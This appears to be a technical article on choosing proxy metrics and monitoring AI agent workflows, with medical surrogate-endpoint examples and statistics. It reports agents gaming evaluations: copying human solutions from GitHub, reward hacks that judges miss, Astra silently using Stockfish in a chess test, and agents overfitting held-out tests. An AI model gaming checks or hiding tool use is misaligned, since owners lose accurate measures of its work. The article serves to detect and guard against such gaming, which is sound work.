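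This seems to conflict with *SpecBench*, where only the held-out tests exposed the problem, but the two studies examined different problems. A program full of stored answers looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, while a database whose parts don't fit together can look like ordinary code until a query fails. The judge's performance in the sign-up experiment depended on the same distinction between visible and hidden success. A failed held-out test doesn't show whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake, so it is better for measuring quality than for detecting cheating.

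Judges are also less reliable when the cheats are more varied. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of reward hack. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks, though newer models may detect more.

An agent can cheat and still produce a correct program. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Held-out tests can't detect it, because the copied solution is correct. NIST counts cases by searching transcripts with a tool and having people confirm each one, and it warns that the tool may miss some.

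### When using a chess engine counts as cheating

The definition matters most when an agent does something the instructions neither allowed nor forbade. In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The instructions said that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

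Hoang then added a link to a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or tools. Astra read it at the start of every run, never used the engine, and lost all five games.

Five attempts are a small sample, but further tests support the result. Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions and ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to one game in ten. Three versions with a linked definition based on "reasoning" had no engine use, while one that defined ability as "your own knowledge" still had engine use in three games.

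Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original experiment couldn't distinguish the two. Developers train models like Astra to use tools, so it was plausible for Astra to interpret its ability as including the available tools. This is a fair objection to calling all 20 games cheating. Astra didn't mention the engine, but that doesn't show that it knowingly broke a rule, because a player who thought engines were allowed might see no reason to mention one.

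For the owner of a workflow, Astra's motive matters less than what its score measured. Its 19 wins in 20 games did not measure how well it could play unaided, whatever it believed about the rules. Motive matters more for predicting what an agent will do next, because an agent that misread an instruction should change its behavior once the instruction is clear, as Astra did.

The commenter Brendan Long objected to Hoang that a user needs to know in advance that a model will do what they meant. The engine use was already known, so Hoang could search for a wording that worked. Someone writing a new task has to guess which words the agent might read differently.

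## How to choose and validate a proxy metric

Before relying on a proxy, an owner needs evidence that workflow changes that improve the proxy also improve the primary objective. Correlation isn't enough, because both may depend on something the workflow can't change, such as problem size. Large scheduling problems, for example, tend to have both more violations in a first draft and longer makespans than small ones. Removing the violations doesn't reduce the size of the problem, so it may not shorten the makespan.

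### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier sign that stands in for the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard for the term: a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this standard into four conditions:

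1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

Correlation is evidence only for condition 3. Condition 4 is much harder to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. In a workflow, two edits that change the proxy by the same amount would also have to change the objective by the same amount. The violation count in the three-job schedule fails this test, since starting B3 earlier cut the makespan by two units but left the count at zero.

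The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed a well-known failure of a surrogate. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and certain drugs suppressed the irregular beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. According to the trial's abstract, on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* page, researchers randomly assigned only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so they knew the drugs improved the surrogate in these patients. Over an average of ten months, patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

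| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this kind of drug to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome in another way. For example, a drug might prevent one death per hundred patients by suppressing irregular beats but cause six through another effect. The CAST researchers could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

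*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's conditions don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can satisfy them even if the treatment's effects on the two aren't causally linked. The conditions are also hard to verify, because condition 4 requires evidence that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, and a small study can easily miss such an effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

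A surrogate may work for one treatment and fail for another, so failure with one treatment doesn't rule it out for others. CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went beyond the evidence when they extended the trial's result to many other heart conditions. Similarly, a proxy that failed for one kind of change may still be useful for another.

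### Learning from past changes

An agent workflow has an advantage over a single drug trial because it makes many changes. If the workflow saves each version, its owner can run the versions from before and after each change and measure the effect on both the proxy and the objective. The useful correlation is between the changes' effects on the proxy and their effects on the objective.

Suppose a plant's agent has proposed six changes to its scheduling program. The owner tests two possible proxies: the number of violations in the program's first draft and the makespan on a set of small problems. The objective is the makespan of the plant's real schedules. The table gives the percentage reduction in each measure, so a positive number is an improvement.

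| Change | Draft violations | Small-problem makespan | Real makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter drafting rules | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra check of each draft | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps along the critical path | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Longer search | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grouping jobs by machine | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| Looser drafts, more repairs | −10 | 2 | 1 |

Draft violations poorly predict whether a change to the scheduling program will shorten the real schedules. Across the six changes, the correlation between the effects on violations and on real makespan is only −0.08. Grouping jobs by machine, for example, removed a fifth of the violations but made the real schedules longer. Violations and makespan do have a correlation of 0.98 across the plant's problems. Problems with 10, 20, 30 and 40 jobs have 12, 25, 33 and 50 violations in their first drafts, and makespans of 210, 390, 620 and 800. But both numbers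 grow with the number of jobs, which the program can't change. The small-problem makespan is a better proxy, with a correlation of 0.91 across changes.

Six changes are too few to be conclusive. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.36 to 0.99 for the small-problem makespan and −0.84 to 0.78 for draft violations. The owner has good reason to prefer the small problems but can't yet rule out that draft violations have some value.

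The sample should also include changes that the gate rejected. If the plant had used draft violations as its gate and measured real makespans only for accepted changes, the owner would never have learned that looser drafts shorten real schedules.

### Allowing for noise

The six-change table treats every effect as exact, but most workflows can only estimate them. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect, which is what a team sees, and the true effect on the objective. This works out as

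quality = *r* / √(1 + noise / signal)

where *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the objective. The signal is how much the true proxy effect varies from one experiment to another, and the noise is the measurement error within one experiment, both expressed as variances.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has an *r* of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as signal, while proxy B has an *r* of 0.5 and equal noise and signal. A's quality is 0.30 and B's is 0.35, so B is better. With 16 times as much data, the noise in each proxy falls to a sixteenth, and A's quality rises to 0.73 while B's rises only to 0.49. For an agent workflow, more data might mean more test questions or more repeated runs in each cycle.

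Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is. An A/B test usually measures the proxy and the objective on the same visitors, so a lucky sample can raise both. In a synthetic example, Tripuraneni and colleagues set the correlation between true effects on the two metrics to 0.2 and the correlation between errors to 0.7, with twice as much variance from error as from true effects. The estimated effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, more than twice the true figure. Their method uses a statistical model to separate true effects from error. A simpler precaution is to split each experiment's data in half and compare the proxy's effect in one half with the objective's effect in the other, so that the two estimates don't share sampling error.

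Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 A/B tests from a large recommendation system. They chose proxies using some of the tests and scored them on the rest. One metric usually agreed with the long-term objective but gave a statistically clear result in only 6% of tests. Another gave a clear result in 37% but agreed much less often. The first scored 0.17 for proxy quality and the second scored 0.26. A weighted combination of three metrics, with weights that changed with the size of the test, scored 0.30.

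Even that is modest. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as they roughly were in this collection, the chance that the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the objective's true effect is

½ + arcsin(quality) / π

At a quality of 0.30, this is about 60%. The figure includes inconclusive tests, which teams normally wouldn't act on, so decisions based on clear results should be right more often.

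The method assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit settings that change quickly. Agent workflows often change quickly. In the sign-up experiment, for example, a proxy that predicted the gains from the first three edits might well have missed the losses from the next three. Past changes also can't show how a proxy behaves at values it has never reached, which is where the extremal variant of Goodhart's law applies.

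### When the objective is measurable but noisy

Some owners can measure the objective in every experiment, but not accurately enough to detect a normal improvement. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows that if they judge changes only by the proxy, collecting more data can make them more likely to accept a change that doesn't improve the objective. Suppose true effects on the proxy and the objective have a correlation of 0.8, and a change has no effect on the objective. With the settings in Chou's simulations, a proxy-only rule with a nominal error rate of 5% would accept the change about 28% of the time with 1,000 people in each group, and about 45% of the time with 20,000. The larger experiment is better at detecting movements in the proxy, including those that don't carry over to the objective.

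Chou's solution is to judge changes by a blend of the two estimated effects:

blend = *a* × proxy effect + (1 − *a*) × objective effect

The proxy's weight *a* falls as the experiment grows. At Netflix, Chou applied this method to 15 A/B tests in which clicks were the proxy and plays were the objective. About 60% of the tested versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. With fewer than about two million people per group, the best blend used clicks alone. At five million, the median size, clicks had 52% of the weight, and at 25 million they had about 10%.

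The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size in the data. Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the 15 tests, not from new experiments. The same reasoning suggests that an agent workflow could rely mostly on a proxy when it has two runs per cycle, and mostly on the objective when it has fifty runs for an important decision.

### Constraints as conditions

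A proxy often has to combine several measures, and a rule that must hold works better as a condition than as a source of points. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested agents on 50 tasks in a simulated company IT system, where hidden procedures can change records after an agent acts. For example, giving an employee too many devices could automatically lower the employee's security clearance, which could make a device they already had against the rules. Gupta and colleagues calculated success under constraint as the average over all tasks of

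*G* × (1 − *V*)

where *G* is 1 if the agent met the goal and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 if it broke any constraint and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Goal met | Goal met with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% |

All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better, and the difference between 2% and 8% is only three tasks. The gap between the columns is more informative. GPT-5.1 met the goal in 11 tasks but broke a rule in 10 of them. If the benchmark had instead given one point for meeting a goal and deducted 0.3 for a violation, GPT-5.1 would have scored 8 points on those 11 tasks, more than an agent with seven successes and no violations.

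The agents often couldn't see the violations they caused. When Gupta and colleagues also gave them a log of every database change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success under constraint rose from 4% to 30%. A strict score can therefore measure the result fairly but be of little help in telling whether the agent was careless or uninformed.

Feasibility-first scoring, described earlier for schedules, applies the same principle, and the threshold of 1.25 times the optimum makes quality a condition too.

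### How weighted sums trade one goal for another

Every weighted sum sets a price at which one component can pay for another. Consider a coding workflow whose score is

0.7 × tests passed + 0.3 × documentation

with both components out of 100. If an hour's work could raise the test component by 2 points or the documentation component by 20, it would add 1.4 to the score through tests or 6 through documentation. An agent that follows the score will write documentation, even though tests have more than twice the weight. Equalising the two would take a weight on tests ten times that on documentation, and the right ratio would change as either kind of work became harder. The owner could instead set a minimum standard for documentation and rank the versions that meet it by their tests.

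A weighted sum can still help an agent decide what to try next. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, describe agents that learn rules from failed runs and then use ordinary code to block actions that break them. While looking for a good rule, their system ranks candidates by

½ × wasted steps caught + ½ × failed runs covered − 2 × useful actions blocked − 2 × actions blocked in successful runs

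with each component expressed as a share. A rule that catches every wasted step and covers every failed run, but blocks 20% of useful actions and 15% of actions in successful runs, scores 0.30. A harmless rule that catches 20% of wasted steps and covers 30% of failed runs scores only 0.25.

The system uses three thresholds, rather than this score, to decide which rules to keep. A rule must cover at least 30% of failed runs and block no more than 15% of useful actions and 10% of actions in successful runs. The harmless rule meets all three thresholds, while the higher-scoring rule exceeds both blocking limits. Checking these thresholds takes very little compute because a program can replay each rule over saved runs without calling a model.

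### Totals that hide types

A total can improve while one kind of error gets worse. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a travel planner that uses fixed code for the overall procedure and a language model for smaller decisions. The paper compares it with ATLAS, an earlier multi-agent planner, on 1,000 requests.

| Violations | ATLAS | New planner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
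| Commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant | 275 | 11 | −96.0% |
| Explicit requests, such as a budget | 265 | 336 | +26.8% |
| Total | 540 | 347 | −35.7% |

The total fell by more than a third, but a traveller who cares mainly about the budget might prefer the old planner. Qiu and colleagues say they focused on writing code for implicit rules, and that adding checks for explicit requests would close the gap. But their abstract reports a 96% reduction in "constraint violations" without mentioning that the figure covers only one type. In a later comparison, they averaged the satisfaction rates for the two types into one score, which would hide this trade-off.

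Even separate counts need checking against other measures. Only 54.4% of the new planner's plans satisfied every commonsense rule, so many more than 11 plans must have broken at least one. The violation counts apparently leave out many failures. The measures for explicit requests also rank the two systems differently. The new planner satisfied a slightly larger share of individual requests than ATLAS (49.8% against 49.4%), but a smaller share of its plans satisfied every request (38.9% against 42.0%).

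Totals can also include errors unrelated to the change being tested. When Zhao and colleagues first checked their agents in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, they found 78 apparent violations with the new rules in force. All 78 came from a separate rule, the same in every version, against repeating actions such as "look around".

### When failed runs end early

The ScienceWorld agents also show how rates can mislead. An agent there has to focus on the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the run immediately. Without the new rules, many runs ended within one or two steps of such a mistake, and 20 runs contained only 220 actions. With the rules, the agents took 625 actions, which gave them more chances to make mistakes but also increased the denominator of the error rate.

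The rate of violations per action can fall even when the number of violations rises. For example, if the short runs contained 14 violations, or 6.4% of actions, the longer runs could contain 30 and still have a lower rate, 4.8%. Raw counts can make early failure look better, because an agent that fails immediately has little time to break other rules. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of runs with at least one violation, which fell from 70% to zero.

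*Outcome based subgroup analysis* discusses a starker example from medicine, a trial that gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks the drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo. Among patients whose heartbeats researchers could record in week six, 8% of the drug group (2 of 24) had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% of the placebo group (13 of 34). The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmias. But nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo, and the percentages excluded them. Counting deaths as bad outcomes changes the rates to 33% on the drug (11 of 33) and 40% on placebo (14 of 35). These rates still leave out 27 patients who had no week-six recording.

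If a workflow averages quality only over the runs that finish, an agent that crashes on every hard problem can have a better average than one that solves them imperfectly. The workflow should report the number of unfinished runs alongside the average, or include each unfinished run in the average with a poor score fixed in advance.

### The case for dense progress scores

Strict success conditions can leave an agent with almost no feedback. If one run in 50 meets the goal without a violation, the other 49 score zero, including any that nearly succeeded. A *dense* progress score gives a reading after every step, so an agent or its controlling software can change approach before the run ends.

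Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, use a dense score to decide which of several language models should take the next step in a task. Large models are more capable but use more energy per call, while very small ones can waste energy through repeated failures. ProgRouter calculates

progress = base + α × subtasks completed + β × recent trend + γ × quality of the latest change

The base and the weights α, β and γ depend on whether the work is invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. A predictor then estimates how much each model would raise the score. ProgRouter weighs that gain against time and energy, and gives the gain more importance when the task is far from finished.

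The table compares ProgRouter with MasRouter, which chooses models based on its initial assessment of the task, and Cascadia, which switches to a larger model when progress stalls. Scores are the percentage of tasks passed, except on research questions, where they measure how well citations support the answers.

| Task | ProgRouter | MasRouter | Cascadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, HumanEval Plus | 93.0 | 90.9 | 84.8 |
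| Code, MBPP | 79.4 | 67.8 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics | 84.3 | 73.6 (over energy budget) | 87.8 |
| Research questions | 92.1 | 89.8 | 89.8 (over energy budget) |

ProgRouter stayed within its energy budget on all four benchmarks and scored highest on three. The evidence for the dense score itself is weaker. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the share of tests passed, the result on HumanEval Plus fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. That benchmark has 164 tasks, so the drop is fewer than five tasks and could easily be chance.

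Another variant used the same progress predictions but always picked the model with the highest predicted gain per unit of cost. It passed only 17.7% of tasks, compared with 19.1% for the smallest model working alone, and used 63% more energy than the full system. Low-cost models scored well on this ratio at each step, but they got stuck and needed repeated attempts to recover. A useful progress signal can therefore lead to poor results when a workflow uses it to make the best-looking choice at each step.

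ProgRouter's predictor learns from the change in the score between steps, so an agent that returns to the same state makes no net gain. The boat-racing agent, by contrast, earned points each time it hit the same targets. Li and colleagues judged the finished work by its tests, answers or citations, not by the progress score. A dense score is probably best used to guide the steps within a run, while a stricter measure is used to judge whether the run succeeded.

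### Simpler metrics in narrower domains

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, argues for metrics that are simpler and harder to game, and for models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He suspects that AI companies repeatedly retrain general models to raise imperfect measures such as user approval, benchmark scores and completion rates for simple tasks, and that each round may add a skill while distorting the model's behavior elsewhere. He says the models are too opaque to know for sure.

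The argument concerns how companies train models, but part of it applies to workflows. A person can check a simple metric by hand, and a metric with one component has no trade-offs between components to exploit. A narrow domain also makes it easier to list the rules an agent must follow. When Qiu and colleagues put such rules into code, they recorded no violations of four types of commonsense rule.

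Simplicity doesn't make a metric hard to game, though. Lines of code and closed support tickets are simple metrics, and completion rates are on Acemoglu's own list of bad targets. A simple metric also leaves more out. The increase in broken travel requests happened in a narrow domain and involved requirements as plain as a budget. The makespan of an independently checked schedule is conveniently simple, but it's a good metric mainly because it measures the plant's goal and the agent can't fake it.

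Proxy metrics are easier to validate in narrow domains, because future changes are more likely to resemble past ones. A plant with two years of scheduling records can test a proxy on hundreds of similar changes. A company whose agent both drafts contracts and repairs code would need separate evidence for each.

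## How to monitor a running workflow against its primary objective

A proxy that predicted the primary objective well on past changes can stop doing so partway through a run, and the owner can't tell this from the proxy's readings alone. The owner therefore needs a *monitor*, a separate program that measures the primary objective at intervals and raises an alarm when the objective stops improving.

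### The monitoring algorithm

A monitor for a scheduling workflow could run these steps after every cycle, or every few cycles if a reading is expensive:

1. Copy the latest schedule to a place the agent can't write to.
2. Calculate the violation count and the makespan from the copy, ignoring any figures the agent has reported.
3. Add a line to a permanent log with both numbers, the version of the schedule and the version of the measuring program.
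4. Compare both numbers with those of the *reference*, the best state confirmed so far. A gain in makespan counts only if it reaches a set *margin*.
5. If the gain counts, measure again. If it holds, make the new state the reference and set the counter of unproductive cycles to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
6. Raise an alarm when the counter reaches a set limit, the *window*, or when a repeated reading confirms that the makespan is worse than the reference by at least the margin.

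The measurement has to cover the whole output. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD system whose agents speed up the software that runs AI models. One agent's rewrite made a component twice as fast on its own but cut the throughput of the complete system by 38%, because it changed the shape of the data that a later component received. Arbor therefore restarts the whole system and runs the full benchmark after each code change. The agent can't edit the benchmark files, and Arbor checks that they haven't changed.

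If an infrastructure fault stops the benchmark from finishing, Arbor records the result as "not measured", keeps the change and doesn't count it as a failure. A scheduling monitor should likewise leave its counter unchanged when a reading is missing. Otherwise, a server fault lasting four cycles would look like a stall. Several missing readings in a row should raise a separate alarm, because the workflow is running unmonitored.

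Park and Choi recommend append-only logs, where a program can add lines but can't change earlier ones. Any summary, such as the best makespan so far, is computed from the log whenever someone needs it. If a program instead overwrites a single "best makespan" field, a wrong value erases the evidence that would expose it. This advice comes from running one deployment, and their experiment with three gates didn't test it.

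### A worked log

A draft with violations has no meaningful makespan, so in this example the monitor runs a fixed repair program on its copy and then measures the repaired schedule. The repair program has to stay the same, since a better one would shorten the schedules even if the agent had done nothing. The program makes some random choices, so repeat runs on one draft vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 time units, although the readings below happen to be closer together. The margin is 3 units, twice that standard deviation, and the window is four cycles.

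| Cycle | Violations | Makespan after repair | Unproductive cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 212 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | 212 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 211 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 212 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 212 | 4 (alarm) |
| 5 | 3 | 211 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 212 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 212 | 7 |

The alarm comes at cycle 4, when the violation count is down 87.5%. An owner who watched only that count would have let the workflow run until the count reached zero at cycle 7, with a makespan no shorter than at the start. Without the margin, the makespan's drop to 211 in cycle 2 would have counted as progress and delayed the alarm to cycle 6.

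The monitor compares each reading with the reference rather than the previous reading because slow progress would otherwise never count. A steady gain of 1 unit per cycle never reaches the 3-unit margin between one cycle and the next, but it does reach it by the third cycle when measured from the reference. A gain of half a unit per cycle takes six cycles to reach the margin, so the alarm comes first, and the owner has to decide whether such slow progress is worth paying for.

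The violation count helps explain the alarm. It was still falling, so the agent was making progress on something that didn't shorten the schedule. If the count had been flat too, the agent might have run out of ideas. A flat makespan can also mean the work is nearly done, for example if the lower bound is 210.

### Choosing the window

A short window produces false alarms, and a long one wastes cycles after progress has stopped. The table assumes a healthy workflow that makes a countable improvement in a random half of its cycles. The last column shows how many violations would remain in the worked log when the alarm came.

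| Window | Chance of a false alarm in 20 healthy cycles | Cycles lost after a stall | Violations at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 48% | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 12% | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 3% | 8 | Log ends first |

The right window depends on how often a workflow normally improves. If each cycle has a chance *p* of a countable improvement, the chance that the next *k* cycles all lack one is

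(1 − *p*)^*k*

Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. At that rate, a window of four consecutive experiments would contain no improvement 89% of the time, and the window would have to be 104 experiments long to bring that chance below 5%.

Long stalls can also end. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei agent that had up to 100 attempts to improve a program for each of 21 tasks. On four tasks it went 17, 20, 35 and 41 attempts with little or no progress, then improved again after changing how it searched. On a fifth task no later attempt beat its result from attempt 24, and on a sixth the last 23 attempts brought no improvement. So the length of a stall alone doesn't show whether it will end.

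Organon's agent also used much shorter windows to adjust its search. On one task it switched to bolder designs after three attempts in a row failed to beat the best result so far, and on another it considered a wider range of starting points after ten. A false alarm does little harm if the agent responds only by adjusting its search. A monitor can therefore have several windows, with a short one for changing direction and a much longer one for stopping the workflow.

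### Measurement noise

The margin of 3 units gives limited protection if the reference is a single reading. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1, so a workflow that has made no progress would still show a gain of at least 3 units about 8% of the time. If the monitor averages four runs of each version, the rate falls to about 0.2%.

Keeping the best of many single readings is worse, because it favors readings that look good by chance. If an unchanged schedule were measured eight times, the lowest reading would on average be about 2.1 units below the true makespan.

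Organon's agent found errors of this kind in its own records. It had recorded one program as 3.29 times as fast as the standard version, but four new runs gave 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. On another task, a program with a recorded cost of 1.16 million had costs between 1.64 and 1.71 million when the agent reran it. The agent then began ranking programs by the average of several runs.

Re-measurement can also go wrong. On one task, the agent's averaging tool counted stored results as new runs, which made its estimates look more certain without adding information. On another, the agent was looking for the best way to pack circles into a square, and its best program gave different arrangements depending on how long it ran, so the agent saved the arrangement itself. A scheduling monitor should likewise save both the schedule and the program that produced it.

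The choice of evaluator can change a score more than random variation between runs does. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) describes a research system called Praxist. One of its programs, which controls a simulated fusion reactor, lasted 1,264 of a possible 1,500 steps in the main test and 1,298 in a repeat. Another evaluator, which copied one simulator for every run instead of building a new one each time, gave 894. A rival controller scored 1,222 in the main test, so Praxist's lead of 42 steps was only slightly larger than the 34-step difference between its own two scores. Comparing the 894 with the rival's 1,222 would have reversed the ranking.

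In Praxist's job-shop project, the policy searched for schedules under a time limit, so a busy computer could change the result. Repeat runs of the original policy on a quiet machine matched exactly, but a run on a heavily loaded machine had two timeouts. A later change raised the average makespan improvement by 0.07 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.21. Li and colleagues called this a tie and kept the change because it brought every decision back within the deadline.

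Testing both versions on the same problems reduces noise in the comparison without requiring more runs. Praxist's final job-shop policy beat the original by 2.0 points on the same 50 simulated episodes, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7. Judging by the separate intervals for the two policies, that interval would have been about 1.8 times as wide if each policy had run on its own set of episodes.

The monitor should also rerun the reference whenever a new candidate scores close to it. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026), a new version of a factory's control program replaces the best one only if its average over several simulations beats the stored average. If the stored average was better than usual by chance, this rule can reject real improvements for many cycles.

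### Spending a limited number of readings

When a reading of the objective is expensive, the owner has to balance its cost against the cost of noticing a stall late. Suppose a reading costs *R*, a cycle costs *C*, and the workflow stalls about once every *S* cycles. If the monitor takes a reading every *k* cycles and one reading is enough to reveal a stall, the stall lasts on average *k*/2 cycles before anyone notices. The combined cost per cycle is

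*R*/*k* + *Ck*/(2*S*)

which is lowest when

*k* = √(2*RS*/*C*)

For example, if a reading costs $20, a cycle costs $5 and the workflow stalls every 50 cycles, the best interval between readings is 20 cycles. At that interval, readings and wasted cycles together cost $2.00 per cycle, compared with $4.25 when readings are 5 cycles apart and $2.90 when they are 50 apart. If it takes four unproductive readings to trigger the alarm, a stall lasts about 3.5 intervals, and the best interval falls to about 8 cycles.

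Scheduled readings of the primary objective shouldn't use up the whole measurement budget. An extra reading is more useful after a sudden jump in the proxy, or before a new version becomes the reference, than when little is changing.

Another way to save readings is to start with a smaller version of the test. In a stock-trading project, Praxist's first tier trained a candidate policy 29 times and its top tier trained it 145 times. The expected times in the project's settings were about one hour for the first tier and four for the top one, but one complete top-tier test took 15 hours. Under Praxist's rules, a high score from a preliminary test can't displace a complete result. Even so, the policy that Li and colleagues chose to report, with growth of 53% a year, had completed only the first tier and broke three of the task's hard constraints. They disclose this, and add that the best policy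 to complete the top tier without violations produced slower growth.

A single measurement can also cover several changes. Arbor's benchmark takes up to an hour, so in one mode several agents edit separate files and the system tests the combined result once. If the result is worse, the test doesn't show which change was responsible, and even a better result may include a harmful change.

### Why a held-out test wears out

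A held-out test gives a fair estimate only while the agent's choices don't depend on it. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about them submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns each sheet's score. The best sheet will score about 54%. The agent can do better by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then answering each question by majority vote across the sheets. This gives about 60% on the test but only 50% on new questions. An agent that keeps whatever raised its held-out score is exploiting the test in the same way, though less efficiently.

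*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes two ways to make a test usable for more checks by revealing less about it. The first, Thresholdout, compares a version's average score on the development data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst receives the held-out average with random noise added. The number of checks this allows grows exponentially with the size of the test, provided the number of times the scores disagree grows no faster than the square of that size. These are rates of growth, so an owner can't use them to calculate how many checks a particular set of 100 problems can support.

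The second method, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers and relies on one of the two being rare. A hundred such answers have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but only about 79 million (roughly 2²⁶) if at most five answers are "yes". The agent's later proposals can then depend on the test in far fewer ways, which limits how well they can adapt to the test's particular questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for competition leaderboards that is easy to add to a monitor. The method reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With this method, the agent in the worked log would have seen 212 after every cycle. The monitor can still record the exact readings for the owner.

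Many agents working in parallel wear out a test faster. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs test data roughly in proportion to

*M*/ε³

where *M* is the number of accounts and ε is the permitted error. Ten agents with separate scores would need about ten times as much data as one, and halving the error would take about eight times as much. An owner could avoid the first cost by giving all the agents a single shared best score.

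Revealing less gives the agent less to learn from, but its performance may suffer only slightly. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, agents that received only "accept" or "reject" did about as well as those that also received the count.

Praxist ran 119 complete evaluations on its 50 job-shop episodes, and Li and colleagues warn that the search may have adapted to those episodes. This is less worrying because most of the gain came from settings that Praxist had fitted on other episodes. A separate set of problems for the final score, like NVIDIA's private leaderboard, would avoid the risk. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar split for research, with one dataset for exploring ideas and a protected one for confirming them before publication.

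### When the objective arrives weeks late

Some objectives take so long to measure that the workflow has run many more cycles by the time a reading arrives. Suppose a company counts paying customers three weeks after each release, and its agent completes ten cycles a week. The first reading of a change comes after 30 cycles. If the alarm requires four weekly readings without improvement, it goes off after about 60 cycles.

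The simplest protection is to let the agent run at most a fixed number of cycles, perhaps 30, past the last release with a measured result, then pause it until the next result arrives. The company should also save each release so that it can match a late result to the version that produced it. If it keeps showing the reference version to a few visitors, it can compare the two groups over the same weeks and avoid attributing a seasonal rise in sales to the agent.

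Meanwhile, the company must rely on an early measure such as trial sign-ups. It can record a forecast of paying customers with each release and compare it with the result three weeks later. If the results fall short of the forecasts several times in a row, the early measure is becoming less reliable, even if customer numbers are still rising.

### A 20-point jump in a health score

An objective that combines several measures can be hard to interpret even when every reading is accurate. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent that scores 236 automated workflows in one of the company's code repositories. In late May, the "ecosystem health" score rose 20 points in a week to 90 out of 100, its largest weekly gain on record, while the quality score stayed at 74 for the fourth week in a row.

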